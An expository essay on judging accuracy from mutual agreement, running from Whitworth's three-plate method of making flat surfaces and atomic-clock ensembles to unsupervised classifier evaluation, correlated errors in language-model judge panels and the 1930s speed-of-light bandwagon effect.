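Ash, in *Whitworth's Method of Generating Accurate Surfaces*, uses three squares of paper to show that three plates can all match one another without being flat. He marks the upper left and lower right corners of each square H for high, and the other two L for low. When he closes any two squares together like a book, every H lands on an L. Holtzapffel was therefore wrong to write that agreement among all three plates "incontestably proves" them to be planes.

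Machinists knew about the fault. Nasmyth lists "cross-winding", or twist, beside convexity and concavity among the errors that Maudslay's own work never showed. Holtzapffel's instructions also include a step that could catch it, in which the machinist, before using colour, lays a straight-edge across the plate along its length, along its width and obliquely, and looks for light underneath. The saddle xy is straight along every line parallel to a side (at y = 1, its height is x), but it is hollow along one diagonal and domed along the other, so only the oblique checks can reveal it.

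The straight-edge can also be made by comparing three strips, and in that case the equations have only one solution. A machinist can turn a thin strip over along its length, which keeps its left end on the left, so there is no mirror image to allow for. If a, b and c are the strips' deviations from a straight line, then a + b = 0, b + c = 0 and c + a = 0 when every pair fits. All three deviations must therefore be zero, which means that all three strips are straight.

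### Turning one plate

For the plates themselves, Ash recommends repeating the comparisons with one plate turned by 90 degrees. This changes its xy into −xy. The other plate, face down, is also −xy, so their heights add up to −2xy instead of zero. High corners now meet high corners, and the colour marks only those corners.

Ash adds that he had looked for a more complicated saddle that would survive the quarter-turn, and had a rough proof that none exists. In fact there are many. One is

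a = xy(x² − y²)

which is proportional to r⁴ sin 4θ, where r is the distance from the centre and θ is the angle around it. It divides the plate into eight sectors, alternately high and low. Replacing x with −x reverses its sign, so three such plates pass the original test. A quarter-turn replaces x with y and y with −x, giving y(−x)(y² − x²), which is the same as xy(x² − y²). The turned plate has exactly the shape it had before, so it still fits. Ash's paper squares could not have shown this, because he marked only the corners and considered the middle, and the height is zero at all of them.

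Turning one plate by 45 degrees puts high sectors where the low ones were and exposes the pattern, but that turn also leaves r⁸ sin 8θ unchanged. Sliding one plate sideways reveals both patterns but not the simple saddle, because a slide by a distance d changes xy into xy − dy, and the extra term is only a tilt. The table shows what happens when all three plates have the same shape and the machinist moves one of a pair before fitting them.

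| Shape of all three plates | Not moved | Turned 180° | Turned 90° | Turned 45° | Slid to the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dome, −x² − y² | exposed | exposed | exposed | exposed | exposed |
| S-curve, x³ | fits | exposed | exposed | exposed | exposed |
| Saddle, xy | fits | fits | exposed | exposed | fits |
| Eight sectors, r⁴ sin 4θ | fits | fits | fits | exposed | exposed |
| Sixteen sectors, r⁸ sin 8θ | fits | fits | fits | fits | exposed |

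### Why repeating the comparison does not help

A consistency check cannot detect changes that leave it satisfied, which mathematicians call its symmetries. Flat plates and matching saddles both pass the three original fits, so passing is no evidence for one over the other (the likelihood ratio is 1). Repeating those fits a thousand times may average out the effects of dust and uneven colour, but it will not show a machinist which kind of plate he has. He needs a comparison that would come out differently for a saddle. Regnault's comparability test also could not detect any unevenness that all air thermometers shared, and agreement between classifiers on yes-or-no questions does not change if every answer is reversed.

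Opticians meet the same problem with glass flats, which they compare by measuring the gap between two surfaces with interfering light. Ai and Wyant (1992), in *Absolute testing of flats decomposed to even and odd functions*, split each surface into four parts, according to whether the part keeps or reverses its sign when x or y changes sign. In *Absolute testing of flats by using even and odd functions*, they find three of the parts exactly. The fourth, which reverses sign with either x or y and includes the saddle, requires turning a flat by 90 degrees, 45, 22.5 and so on. Each turn recovers half of the components that are still unknown, so no finite number of turns recovers them all, but on a smooth surface the first two recover most of what matters.

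The choice of angles can matter more than the number of measurements. *Test Optics Error Removal* (Evans and Kestner, 1996) proves that if an optician measures a piece at N equally spaced angles and rotates the data back to a common position, this removes every instrument error that varies around the circle, except patterns that repeat N times per turn or a multiple of N times. Eight equally spaced angles therefore miss patterns that repeat 8, 16, 24 times and so on. The optician could instead use a set of four equally spaced angles and a set of five, which also take eight measurements in total because they share a starting position. Together they miss only the patterns that both sets miss, which repeat 20, 40, 60 times and so on.

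### Measuring with an inaccurate square

*Self-Calibration* (Evans, Hocken and Estler, 1996) surveys methods for measuring the dimensions of parts accurately without any object that someone else has calibrated, including reversal, redundancy and error separation.

In a reversal, the machinist measures the same thing twice and arranges for the unwanted error to change sign. Cutting Tool Engineering's *Reversal techniques in measurement* (2014) gives the example of checking whether two directions of motion on a machine tool are at right angles. The machinist lines up one side of a metal or granite square with the first motion, then runs a dial gauge along the other side using the second motion. The gauge shows the machine's error m plus the square's own error e. He then turns the square over and measures the same side along the same line from the opposite direction, so that the square's error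 counts the other way:

first reading = m + e
second reading = m − e

If the readings are 12 and 4 micrometres (invented figures), the average gives m = 8 and half the difference gives e = 4. He has measured the machine with an inaccurate square and found the square's error as well. Bricklayers do the same when they turn a spirit level end for end. The method works only if nothing else changes between the readings. If a speck of dirt tilts the square by an extra 2 micrometres the second time, the average will be wrong by 1, and he can't detect this from the two readings alone.

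Redundancy relies on a constraint that the measurements must satisfy together. *Uncertainty Analysis for Angle Calibrations Using Circle Closure* (Estler, 1998) analyses methods that rely on the angles around a full circle adding up to 360 degrees. Suppose a technician divides a circle into four angles of roughly 90 degrees and compares each with an uncalibrated reference angle. They differ from it by +3, −1, +4 and +2 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). These differences add up to 8 arcseconds, so four times the reference must be 8 arcseconds less than 360 degrees. The reference is therefore 2 arcseconds less than 90 degrees, and the four angles differ from 90 degrees by +1, −3, +2 and 0 arcseconds.

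Error separation is a way to work out how much each component contributes to a reading. In *A self-calibration scheme to monitor long-term changes in linear and rotary axis*, Onishi, Ibaraki and colleagues (2022) mount a roughly cylindrical test piece of unknown shape on a machine's rotating table and probe it with the table at different angles. Bumps on the cylinder turn with the table but errors in the machine's straight-line motions don't, so they produce different patterns in the readings.

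### Flatness and length

Flatness needs no external standard because geometry defines it. If every pair of three plates fits together however the machinist turns or slides them, all three must be flat. A reference plate would add nothing if the three passed all these comparisons perfectly. Thermometers, by contrast, could agree perfectly and all be wrong about the temperature of the bath. The flatness of real plates is limited by which comparisons the machinist has made and by the smallest gap the marking colour can show. *The testing of plane surfaces* (1912) states that making three plates together is the only way to originate a true plane, but that the result is true only within the limits of the marking process.

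Length has no such definition. Onishi and colleagues point out that no self-calibration scheme can find the absolute size of a test piece if the machine's positioning error is completely unknown. With their method, they can measure how far the cylinder departs from a circle, but they still have to check one of the machine's axes against an object of known length. If everything in a workshop grew by 1%, the flat plates would still be flat, the squares would still be square and every plug would still fit its hole.

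Whitworth's measuring machine combined the two kinds of quantity. According to Grace's Guide, it held a steel bar between two parallel flat faces, one of which moved on a screw with 20 threads to the inch. A wheel on the screw had 500 divisions, so turning it by one division moved the face by a ten-thousandth of an inch. Whitworth could make the faces flat by comparing plates, but he had to get the inch from somewhere else. If the screw had actually been cut with 19 threads to the inch, the machine would still have ranked his gauges correctly by size, but every length it gave would have been about 5% too small.

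## Atomic clocks and classifiers judged only against one another

As with Whitworth's measuring machine, comparison can settle only some questions about clocks. A clock can be unsteady, running slightly fast one day and slightly slow the next, and it can also run at the wrong rate all the time. By comparing three or more clocks, metrologists can work out how unsteady each one is without a better clock to check them against, but they can't find the length of a second this way. Statisticians use almost the same algebra to estimate how often classifiers are right when nobody has the answers. Both groups assume that the errors are independent, which is sometimes false for clocks and badly wrong for language models.

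### The three-cornered hat

In an atomic clock, electronic circuits keep an oscillator tuned to a natural frequency of an atom, often caesium or hydrogen. The oscillator's frequency still wanders slightly. To measure this, metrologists average the frequency over successive intervals, such as days, and note how much the average changes from one interval to the next. Half the mean squared change is the Allan variance. But a laboratory can measure a clock's frequency only against another clock, so the variance it calculates includes the wandering of both.

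Gray and Allan (1974), in *A Method for Estimating the Frequency Stability of an Individual Oscillator*, separated the two by adding a third clock. Write A, B and C for the variances of the three clocks, and AB for the variance of the difference between the first two. If the clocks wander independently, the variances add:

AB = A + B
AC = A + C
BC = B + C

Adding the equations for AB and AC and subtracting the one for BC leaves 2A, so

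A = (AB + AC − BC) / 2

Metrologists call this method the three-cornered hat. Suppose the true variances of clocks A, B and C are 1, 4 and 9. The laboratory doesn't know these values, but it compares the clocks in pairs and measures variances of 5 for AB, 10 for AC and 13 for BC. The formula gives (5 + 10 − 13)/2 = 1 for A, the steadiest clock, even though the laboratory compared it only with two less steady ones. The matching sums give 4 for B and 9 for C.

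Gray and Allan tested the method on eight simulated caesium clocks, because in a simulation they could calculate the right answer. One clock was about ten times steadier than the others from day to day. They formed all 21 groups of three that included it, applied the formula to 800 days of differences, and averaged the results, giving more weight to the groups with less noise. The estimate came very close to the true figure. They had no true figure for real clocks, so they checked a prediction instead. They added the estimated noise of a hydrogen clock to that of a time scale built from several caesium clocks, and the total nearly matched the noise they measured between the two.

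### When clocks share their noise

The formula fails if the clocks wander together. Gray and Allan didn't think this a serious limitation, because anyone who cares enough about a clock's stability to measure it has probably isolated the clock properly. But clocks in the same building may, for instance, respond to the same changes in temperature. If A and B share noise, part of their wandering cancels when the laboratory compares them, and AB comes out too small by twice their covariance, which measures how far two quantities vary together.

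| Covariance of A and B | AB | AC | BC | Estimate of A (true value 1) | Estimate of B (true value 4) | Estimate of C (true value 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 13 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 10 | 13 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 9.5 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 10 | 13 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 10.5 |

A variance is an average of squares and cannot be negative, so the −0.5 shows that something is wrong. With a covariance of 0.5, the estimate for A is half the true value, but all three figures look reasonable. If all three clocks shared the same disturbance equally, it would cancel out of every comparison, and each clock would seem steadier than it is.

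*Application of Three-Cornered Hats for Frequency Stability Analysis of Atomic Clock* (2012) reports negative variance estimates for one of three hydrogen masers (clocks that use hydrogen atoms) at averaging times above 4,000 seconds, and suggests that the clocks were probably correlated. But Gray and Allan had pointed out that independent clocks can also produce them by chance, if the clock under test is very steady and the others are noisy.

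Tavella and Premoli (1991), in *Characterization of frequency standard instability by estimation of their covariance matrix*, dropped the assumption that the clocks are independent. With three clocks, the laboratory must estimate three variances and three covariances from only three measurements, so infinitely many solutions fit. They kept only solutions that some set of real clocks could have, which rules out negative variances, and chose the one with the least correlation overall. Torcaso and colleagues (2000), in *Estimating the stability of N clocks with correlations*, extended the approach and applied it to clocks at the US Naval Observatory. They also worked out how to weight correlated clocks so that their average is as steady as possible.

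These methods replace impossible answers with possible ones, which may still be wrong. When the ordinary formula gives an acceptable result, Tavella and Premoli's method gives the same result. It would leave the 0.5 in the middle row of the table unchanged, because zero correlation fits those measurements.

### International Atomic Time

The world's official time comes from comparing clocks on a much larger scale. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) calculates it in two stages. According to BIPM's *Establishment of International Atomic Time and Coordinated Universal Time*, the first is a weighted average of about 450 atomic clocks at more than 80 timing centres. BIPM chooses the weights to keep this average steady over long periods, and does not yet try to match the official length of the second.

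Since January 2014, BIPM has given more weight to clocks whose frequency it can predict, whereas before it favoured clocks whose frequency changed little. The new rule suits hydrogen masers, whose frequency drifts predictably. In BIPM's report on its work from 2011 to 2015, 38% of the masers reach the maximum weight in an average month, compared with less than 1% of the caesium clocks. The maximum matters because a clock with a large weight pulls the average towards itself, and then appears to keep better time than it does.

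Comparing clocks only with one another doesn't fix the length of the second. *The statistical modeling of atomic clocks and the design of time scales* (Levine, 2012) lists the frequencies of five caesium clocks of the same type at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. All five gained on the institute's own time scale, by between about 2 and 16 nanoseconds a day. Levine calls it a coincidence that all five ran fast. Their average would have gained about 7 nanoseconds a day, and nobody could have found this by comparing the five with one another. The Allan variance doesn't reveal it either, because a constant difference in frequency drops out of the calculation.

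For the second stage, BIPM uses primary frequency standards, laboratory instruments built to reproduce the definition of the second. The second is defined as 9,192,631,770 cycles of the radiation from a particular transition in an undisturbed caesium atom. Magnetic fields, collisions and heat radiation always disturb real atoms, so physicists estimate each effect and correct for it. They also correct for the laboratory's height, because gravity affects a clock's rate. Many of these instruments run only some of the time. Levine compares the ensemble of ordinary clocks to a flywheel that carries the time forward between calibrations. BIPM checks the rate of the ensemble's average against the primary standards and adjusts it when necessary, which it calls steering. The result is International Atomic Time. Adding leap seconds gives Coordinated Universal Time, the basis of civil time.

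The ordinary clocks therefore supply stability, and the primary standards supply accuracy. Nobody has a perfect clock to copy, so the standards get their accuracy from the definition of the second and from physical theory. An effect that no physicist had thought of could still make them all wrong.

BIPM needed the primary standards to discover a fault in the average itself. Before August 2011, its model for predicting clock frequencies ignored the drift of hydrogen masers, and the average slowed relative to the standards by 1.3 parts in 10¹⁷ per day. A clock that started at the correct rate and drifted this way would be about 75 nanoseconds behind after a year and, because the error grows with the square of the time, about 7.5 microseconds behind after ten. Adding more clocks would not have helped if BIPM had predicted their frequencies with the same model. BIPM fixed the fault by adopting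 a model that includes the drift of the masers and the ageing of the caesium clocks. Steering corrections from the outside standard then became rare, and BIPM made none from November 2012 to the end of the period its report covers.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Doctors' records raise a similar problem. Several observers may write down different answers for the same patient, and nobody may have the true one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates anyway. In simplified form, the procedure is:

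1. Guess the true answers, for instance by taking the majority's.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and estimate how often each observer makes each kind of mistake.
3. Work out the answers again, giving more weight to observers who seem to make fewer mistakes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures settle.

This loop resembles the repeated correction of the air thermometer but is less reliable. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013) warn in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* that the loop often settles on a solution that is not the best fit to the data, and that the first guess can determine which solution it reaches.

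For three classifiers that answer yes-or-no questions, a formula does the job without a loop. Suppose that half of the true answers are yes, that each classifier is equally accurate on both kinds of question, and that their errors are independent. Let p be a classifier's accuracy, and define q = 2p − 1, so that q is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for a coin toss. Two classifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong. The probability of this is

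p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Let m₁₂ be twice this agreement rate, minus 1. Multiplying out gives m₁₂ = q₁q₂. The other two pairs work the same way, so

q₁² = m₁₂ × m₁₃ / m₂₃

This is the three-cornered hat with multiplication in place of addition. Taking logarithms gives log q₁ = (log m₁₂ + log m₁₃ − log m₂₃)/2.

Suppose the accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so the q values are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Someone without an answer key sees only that classifiers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the questions, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. From these rates she calculates m₁₂ = 0.48, m₁₃ = 0.32 and m₂₃ = 0.24. Then q₁² = 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64, so q₁ = 0.8 and classifier 1's accuracy is 0.9. The same calculation gives accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7 for the other two.

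Parisi and colleagues' version works even when yes and no are not equally common, and it ranks any number of classifiers from the covariances of their answers. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, added statistics for groups of three classifiers to estimate the accuracies as well as the ranking. Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, extended the idea to models that output probabilities. Their method needs three sources of evidence that are independent once the true answer is fixed, and they note that two are not enough for an exact estimate.

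### The better-than-chance assumption

The formula gives q₁², so it doesn't determine whether q₁ is positive or negative. Accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would make the q values −0.8, −0.6 and −0.4 and leave every product the same, because reversing every answer doesn't affect the check. Steinhardt and Liang give the example of a program that has learned to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart and is then given data in which the two labels are swapped. No amount of unlabelled data could reveal the change. With more than two categories, any reshuffling of the labels causes the same problem.

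Choosing the positive root requires assuming, as with the 101 judges, that the classifiers do better than chance. Parisi and colleagues assume that most of them do. With three classifiers, assuming it of one is enough, because positive values of m mean that all three q values have the same sign. A few questions with known answers can provide evidence for the assumption. Suppose classifier 1 is right either 90% or 10% of the time, and both seem equally likely. If it gets three such questions right, the odds in favour of 90% become 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1.

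### Copies and cartels

Independence is much harder to secure. Suppose classifiers 1 and 2 are copies of one program that is right 80% of the time, and classifier 3 is independent and right 70% of the time. The copies always agree, so m₁₂ = 1. Each has m = 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 with classifier 3. Then

q₁² = 1 × 0.24 / 0.24 = 1

and the formula gives both copies an accuracy of 100%. It gives classifier 3, the only one that adds independent evidence, 62%. Nothing in the numbers looks wrong.

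Some dependent classifiers do produce a warning in the form of an impossible estimate. Suppose classifier 1 is right 90% of the time, and classifier 2 makes all of its mistakes plus another 10%. With the same classifier 3, the formula gives classifier 1 an accuracy of about 102%, which is impossible, like a negative variance. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) describes a more sensitive warning. Accuracy on a finite test is a ratio of whole numbers, so if the estimate contains a square root that does not simplify, it must be wrong, and the errors were not exactly independent. In the example with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, changing the agreement between classifiers 1 and 2 from 74 to 75 questions in a hundred triggers the warning, because q₁² becomes 2/3. Even unrelated classifiers rarely have errors that overlap by exactly the expected amount,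 so almost any real set will trigger it. It also misses the identical copies, because their estimated accuracy of 100% is a ratio of whole numbers.

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, handled dependent errors in the same way as Tavella and Premoli. If the errors of N classifiers may be related, the agreement rates give N fewer equations than unknowns, the same shortfall as for N clocks. Platanios and colleagues chose the solution with the least dependence between errors. One of their tests used a system that learns facts from the web and has several classifiers for each category. One classifier might classify a name as a city because it ends in "burgh", and another because it follows "mayor of". On two real data sets, their estimates came within a few percentage points of the true error rates.

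The results are good evidence for classifiers that look at different features, as those two do. The method would still wrongly rate the copies as perfect, because it chooses the solution with the least dependence between errors, and perfect copies have no errors to share. In a later paper with the same main title, Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) added logical constraints between categories. If nothing can be both a city and a fruit, a system that puts one name in both categories has made at least one mistake. These constraints let the method find errors even when the classifiers agree about each category.

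More classifiers can also reveal shared errors. With four independent ones, m₁₂ × m₃₄ should equal m₁₃ × m₂₄, since both are the product of all four q values. If classifiers 1 and 2 are the two copies, and 3 and 4 are independent classifiers that are each right 70% of the time, the first product is 0.16 and the second is about 0.058, so the four are not all independent. The user can't tell from the mismatch whether classifiers 1 and 2 share errors or classifiers 3 and 4 do.

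Parisi and colleagues studied a cartel, a group of classifiers that aim at some false set of answers instead of the truth. A small cartel among classifiers that aim at the truth leaves a distinctive pattern in the covariances, and their method can resist the cartel's influence. But their equations also imply that the pattern would vanish if every classifier belonged to the cartel. The calculation would then give each classifier's accuracy at reproducing the false answers, and the result would look like accuracy about the world. The same thing would happen without any coordination if all the classifiers had learned the same misconception.

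### How often language models make the same mistakes

Language models have many chances to learn the same misconceptions, because developers train them on overlapping text with similar methods. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often pairs of models made the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. The first leaderboard had 71 models and 14,042 questions, and the second had 349 models and 12,032 questions. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, averaged across pairs, where random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. On the second, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

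Random choice is a low baseline for this overlap, because when a question has one tempting wrong answer, two people who had never met might both choose it. That would explain some of the overlap without any shared training, but it would not make a vote more reliable, since the models would still give the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues found more overlap between models from the same company or with the same underlying design. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when their makers and designs were different.

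Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a measure that allows for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two models of the same accuracy would agree if their mistakes were unrelated. For example, two models that each get 90% of yes-or-no questions right should agree on 82% of them by chance. If they agree on 91%, the similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models assign to each answer. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each band. The more capable models made more similar mistakes.

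This matters when one model grades another. A judge that would give the same wrong answer will mark it as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the answers of 39 others without an answer key, and the grades rose with the similarity between judge and candidate, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because good models resemble good judges, but Goel and colleagues still found a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. In one case, a large model in Alibaba's Qwen family judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of those from a Meta Llama model. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

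### What a panel of AI judges is worth

Developers often try to avoid the faults of a single judge by taking a vote among several. To estimate how much independent evidence a panel provides, researchers borrow a formula from survey sampling:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The panel is worth n independent votes if ρ is 0 and one vote if ρ is 1. As n grows, the result approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it, because averaging does not remove the error the judges share, like the 5 grams on the kitchen scale.

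In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers. In the main test, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The reference answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority choice of 100 people. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.18 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could not have raised that above about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%.

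Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on items where at least 80% of the people agreed. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Using models from different companies helped little, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies.

Later studies found the same pattern elsewhere. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check labels for online shopping. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked judges which of two responses was better. The study compared small open-weight models, each run with two prompts, to three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

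| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven developers | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*, models and prompts | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, five small models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, six leading and five small models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

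The three leading models were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Mixing them with other models increased the number of effective votes but did not always improve the verdicts. On one data set, the three leading models together were right 93.3% of the time and the mixed panel 91.5%. On another, about the safety of responses, the mixed panel was right 71.3% of the time and the three leading models 68.0%. Hossain and colleagues caution that effective votes measure lost information and do not predict how accurate a majority will be.

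Studies disagree about whether a panel beats its best member. It did in *SynthAVE*. In Kohli's main test the two were level, and on a similar data set the best judge scored 84.2% against the panel's 77.7%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% and the best single model 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this is weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that the models collectively know the answers. If 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

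Comparing a panel with its best member also favours the member, since nobody can identify the best judge without an answer key. The nine judges in Kohli's main test averaged about 67.5% and the panel scored 72.0%, so using the panel would have been better, on average, than picking a judge blindly. Agreement was also some evidence of accuracy, since the majority was right 90.9% of the time when all nine judges agreed and 63.1% of the time when any of them differed. But if the judges had been independent, only about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts would have been wrong, rather than 9.1%.

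More sophisticated ways of combining the votes did not fix this. Dawid and Skene's method scored 70.7% on the same test, slightly worse than a simple majority vote. Part of the problem was that the judges tended to make the same errors. On items that all nine got wrong, about half of the mistakes were reports of a contradiction where people saw none, although contradictions made up only about a sixth of the reference answers. A method that rewards agreement will tend to give more weight to judges that share such a bias.

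Researchers need an answer key to measure shared errors, so they need one even to find out whether they could have done without it. The key can be small and imperfect. Kohli's estimate of the panel's effective votes settled after about 200 items with known answers. When Hossain and colleagues reversed up to 10% of their reference labels at random, the average correlation for their ten judges rose only from 0.208 to 0.226.

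## The speed of light from 1935 to 1950, when agreeing measurements were wrong

Judges can also share an error because each knows what answer the others expect. Between 1935 and 1941, three groups of physicists measured the speed of light and got nearly the same figure, about 299,773 kilometres per second. This was about 19 kilometres per second too low, a larger error than any of the groups had allowed for.

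Albert Michelson designed the most ambitious of these experiments, which began near Laguna Beach, California, in 1929. He died early in the work, and Francis Pease and Fred Pearson carried on, collecting almost 3,000 measurements. They sent light from a rotating mirror to a fixed mirror and back through a mile-long vacuum tube. The rotating mirror turned slightly while the light was travelling, which shifted the returning image to one side, and they calculated the travel time from this shift. Anderson and Hüttel used a Kerr cell, an electrically controlled shutter that makes a beam brighten and dim at a steady rate. They sent the beam along two paths of different lengths and compared the timing of the two signals.

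The table lists their results and the ones that replaced them, in kilometres per second, mostly as Isaac gives them.

| Year | Experimenter | Method | Result | Difference from modern value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1935 | Michelson, Pease and Pearson | Rotating mirror | 299,774 ± 6 | −18.5 |
| 1937 | Anderson | Kerr cell | 299,771 ± 15 | −21.5 |
| 1940 | Hüttel | Kerr cell | 299,771 ± 10 | −21.5 |
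| 1941 | Anderson | Kerr cell | 299,776 ± 14 | −16.5 |
| 1947 | Essen | Resonating metal cavity | 299,793 ± 9 | +0.5 |
| 1949 | Bergstrand | Kerr cell | 299,796 ± 2 | +3.5 |
| 1949 | Aslakson | Radar | 299,792.4 ± 2.4 | −0.1 |
| 1950 | Bergstrand | Kerr cell | 299,792.7 ± 0.25 | +0.2 |

The modern value of the speed of light is 299,792.458 km/s. According to Beauchemin and Staley (2026), in *Uncertainty*, this value became exact by definition in 1983, based on a 1972 measurement with an error of about a metre per second.

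Physicists took their value for the speed of light from Raymond Birge of the University of California, Berkeley, who compiled recommended values for the constants of physics. In *Kuhn’s ‘5th Law of Thermodynamics’*, Bokulich and Bocchi describe how he searched the literature, often reworked other people's raw data, and decided which results to average and which to discard. In 1929 he recommended 299,796 ± 4 km/s, which was nearly right. In 1934, drawing partly on early data from the Laguna Beach experiment, he changed this to 299,776 ± 4 km/s, which was less accurate but had the same stated error. He recommended that figure again after reviewing the evidence in 1941.

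### Agreement closer than the errors allowed

Nobody in 1941 could compare these results with the modern value, but anyone could check whether they scattered as much as they should. The usual test is chi-squared. The physicist averages the results, giving more weight to those with smaller errors, and gets 299,773.3 for the first four. She then divides each result's distance from this average by its stated error, squares the answers and adds them up:

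χ² = (0.7/6)² + (2.3/15)² + (2.3/10)² + (2.7/14)² ≈ 0.13

If the errors are independent and about as large as stated, chi-squared should be around 3, the number of degrees of freedom (one less than the number of results). Here it is far smaller. Independent results with errors of that size would agree this closely only about 1% of the time. Physicists usually worry about values that are too large, which mean that the results disagree.

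That figure exaggerates how surprising the agreement is, because Anderson's two results are not independent. Without the earlier one, chi-squared is about 0.10 where 2 is expected, and a value that low would occur by chance about 5% of the time. A sound correction also brought the results closer together. Anderson and Hüttel originally published 299,764 and 299,768, and Birge raised both figures to account for the speed of a light signal in air. With the original figures, chi-squared for all four results is about 0.64, which is low but not alarming.

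In 1957 Birge reviewed a larger set of eight results, by six investigators using four different methods, and found that they agreed about twice as well as their stated errors implied. He thought it very unlikely that the faults of four methods would all push the answer in the same direction by about the same amount. In a passage that Isaac quotes, he attributed the agreement to how investigators work. A new apparatus has many faults, and its first results are usually far from the accepted value. The investigator looks for faults and corrects them until the result comes close to that value, then stops.

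Suppose an apparatus has two faults, one lowering the result by 35 and the other by 17 (the figures are invented). It first gives 299,740. The experimenter corrects the larger fault, and the result rises to 299,775. He publishes because this nearly matches the accepted value of 299,776. If the accepted value had been 299,792, he would have kept looking and might have found the second fault. His correction was sound, but his decision to stop there biased the result, and no record of what he did to the apparatus would show a mistake.

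Physicists call the result a bandwagon effect. Birge inferred his explanation of it and did not catch anyone stopping early. The true errors were 16 to 22 kilometres per second, larger than any of the stated ones, so the small chi-squared can't be explained by cautious experimenters overstating their errors. Anderson and Hüttel may also have shared a fault of the Kerr-cell method. Bergstrand later got the right answer with a Kerr cell, but only after redesigning the measurement so that he read a sharp zero instead of a blurred maximum.

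Birge himself contributed to this bandwagon effect. The Laguna Beach measurements formed a sharp peak with long tails. He treated the peak as good observations and the tails as bad ones, and calculated the error of ±6 from the good ones alone. The experimenters had published ±11. The standard deviation of all the data was 13.3, which would have put the modern value about 1.4 standard deviations away instead of 3. Selecting data that agree with the majority makes a shared error look more certain, as does training a classifier on its own most confident labels. There had also been a warning when Time magazine reported that Pease and Pearson had announced systematic variations in their measurements, large enough to raise the question of whether the speed of light was constant.

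### Radar distances that did not fit

The challenge to Birge's figure came from radar engineers, who needed the speed of light to calculate distances. In the Second World War, British and American crews located aircraft by timing radar signals between the aircraft and two ground stations. Distance is speed multiplied by time, so a speed that is too low makes every distance too short. Birge's figure was low by about one part in 18,000, or 16 metres in 300 kilometres. Engineers working on Oboe, a British system for bombing targets that the crew could not see, found systematic discrepancies and removed most of them by using 299,787.6 km/s.

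Carl Aslakson met the same problem while adapting an American system, Shoran, for surveying. He compared its distances with ones measured on the ground and found that the gap grew in proportion to the distance. This suggested a wrong value for the speed of light, which would change every distance by the same percentage, rather than an uncorrected delay in the electronics, which would add the same error to every line regardless of length. He checked the equipment and the calculations first. As a last resort, he took the ground distances as correct, worked out the speed from them, and got 299,792.4 km/s. He then learned that Mary Jane Camplair at the Army Map Service had already analysed the same discrepancy, and that her correction implied 299,792.3.

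The ground distances were a good check because surveyors had obtained them from measured baselines and angles, without using the speed of light, so Birge's error could not have affected them. But the distances had errors of their own. Aslakson recalls in *The Velocity of Light* that surveyors usually claimed an accuracy of only one part in 25,000 or 50,000, not much finer than the discrepancy. The radar researchers had also devised their own corrections for the atmosphere, which made it harder for them to tell physicists that the accepted value was wrong. Aslakson thinks physicists accepted that it was wrong only because new laboratory results agreed with the radar measurements.

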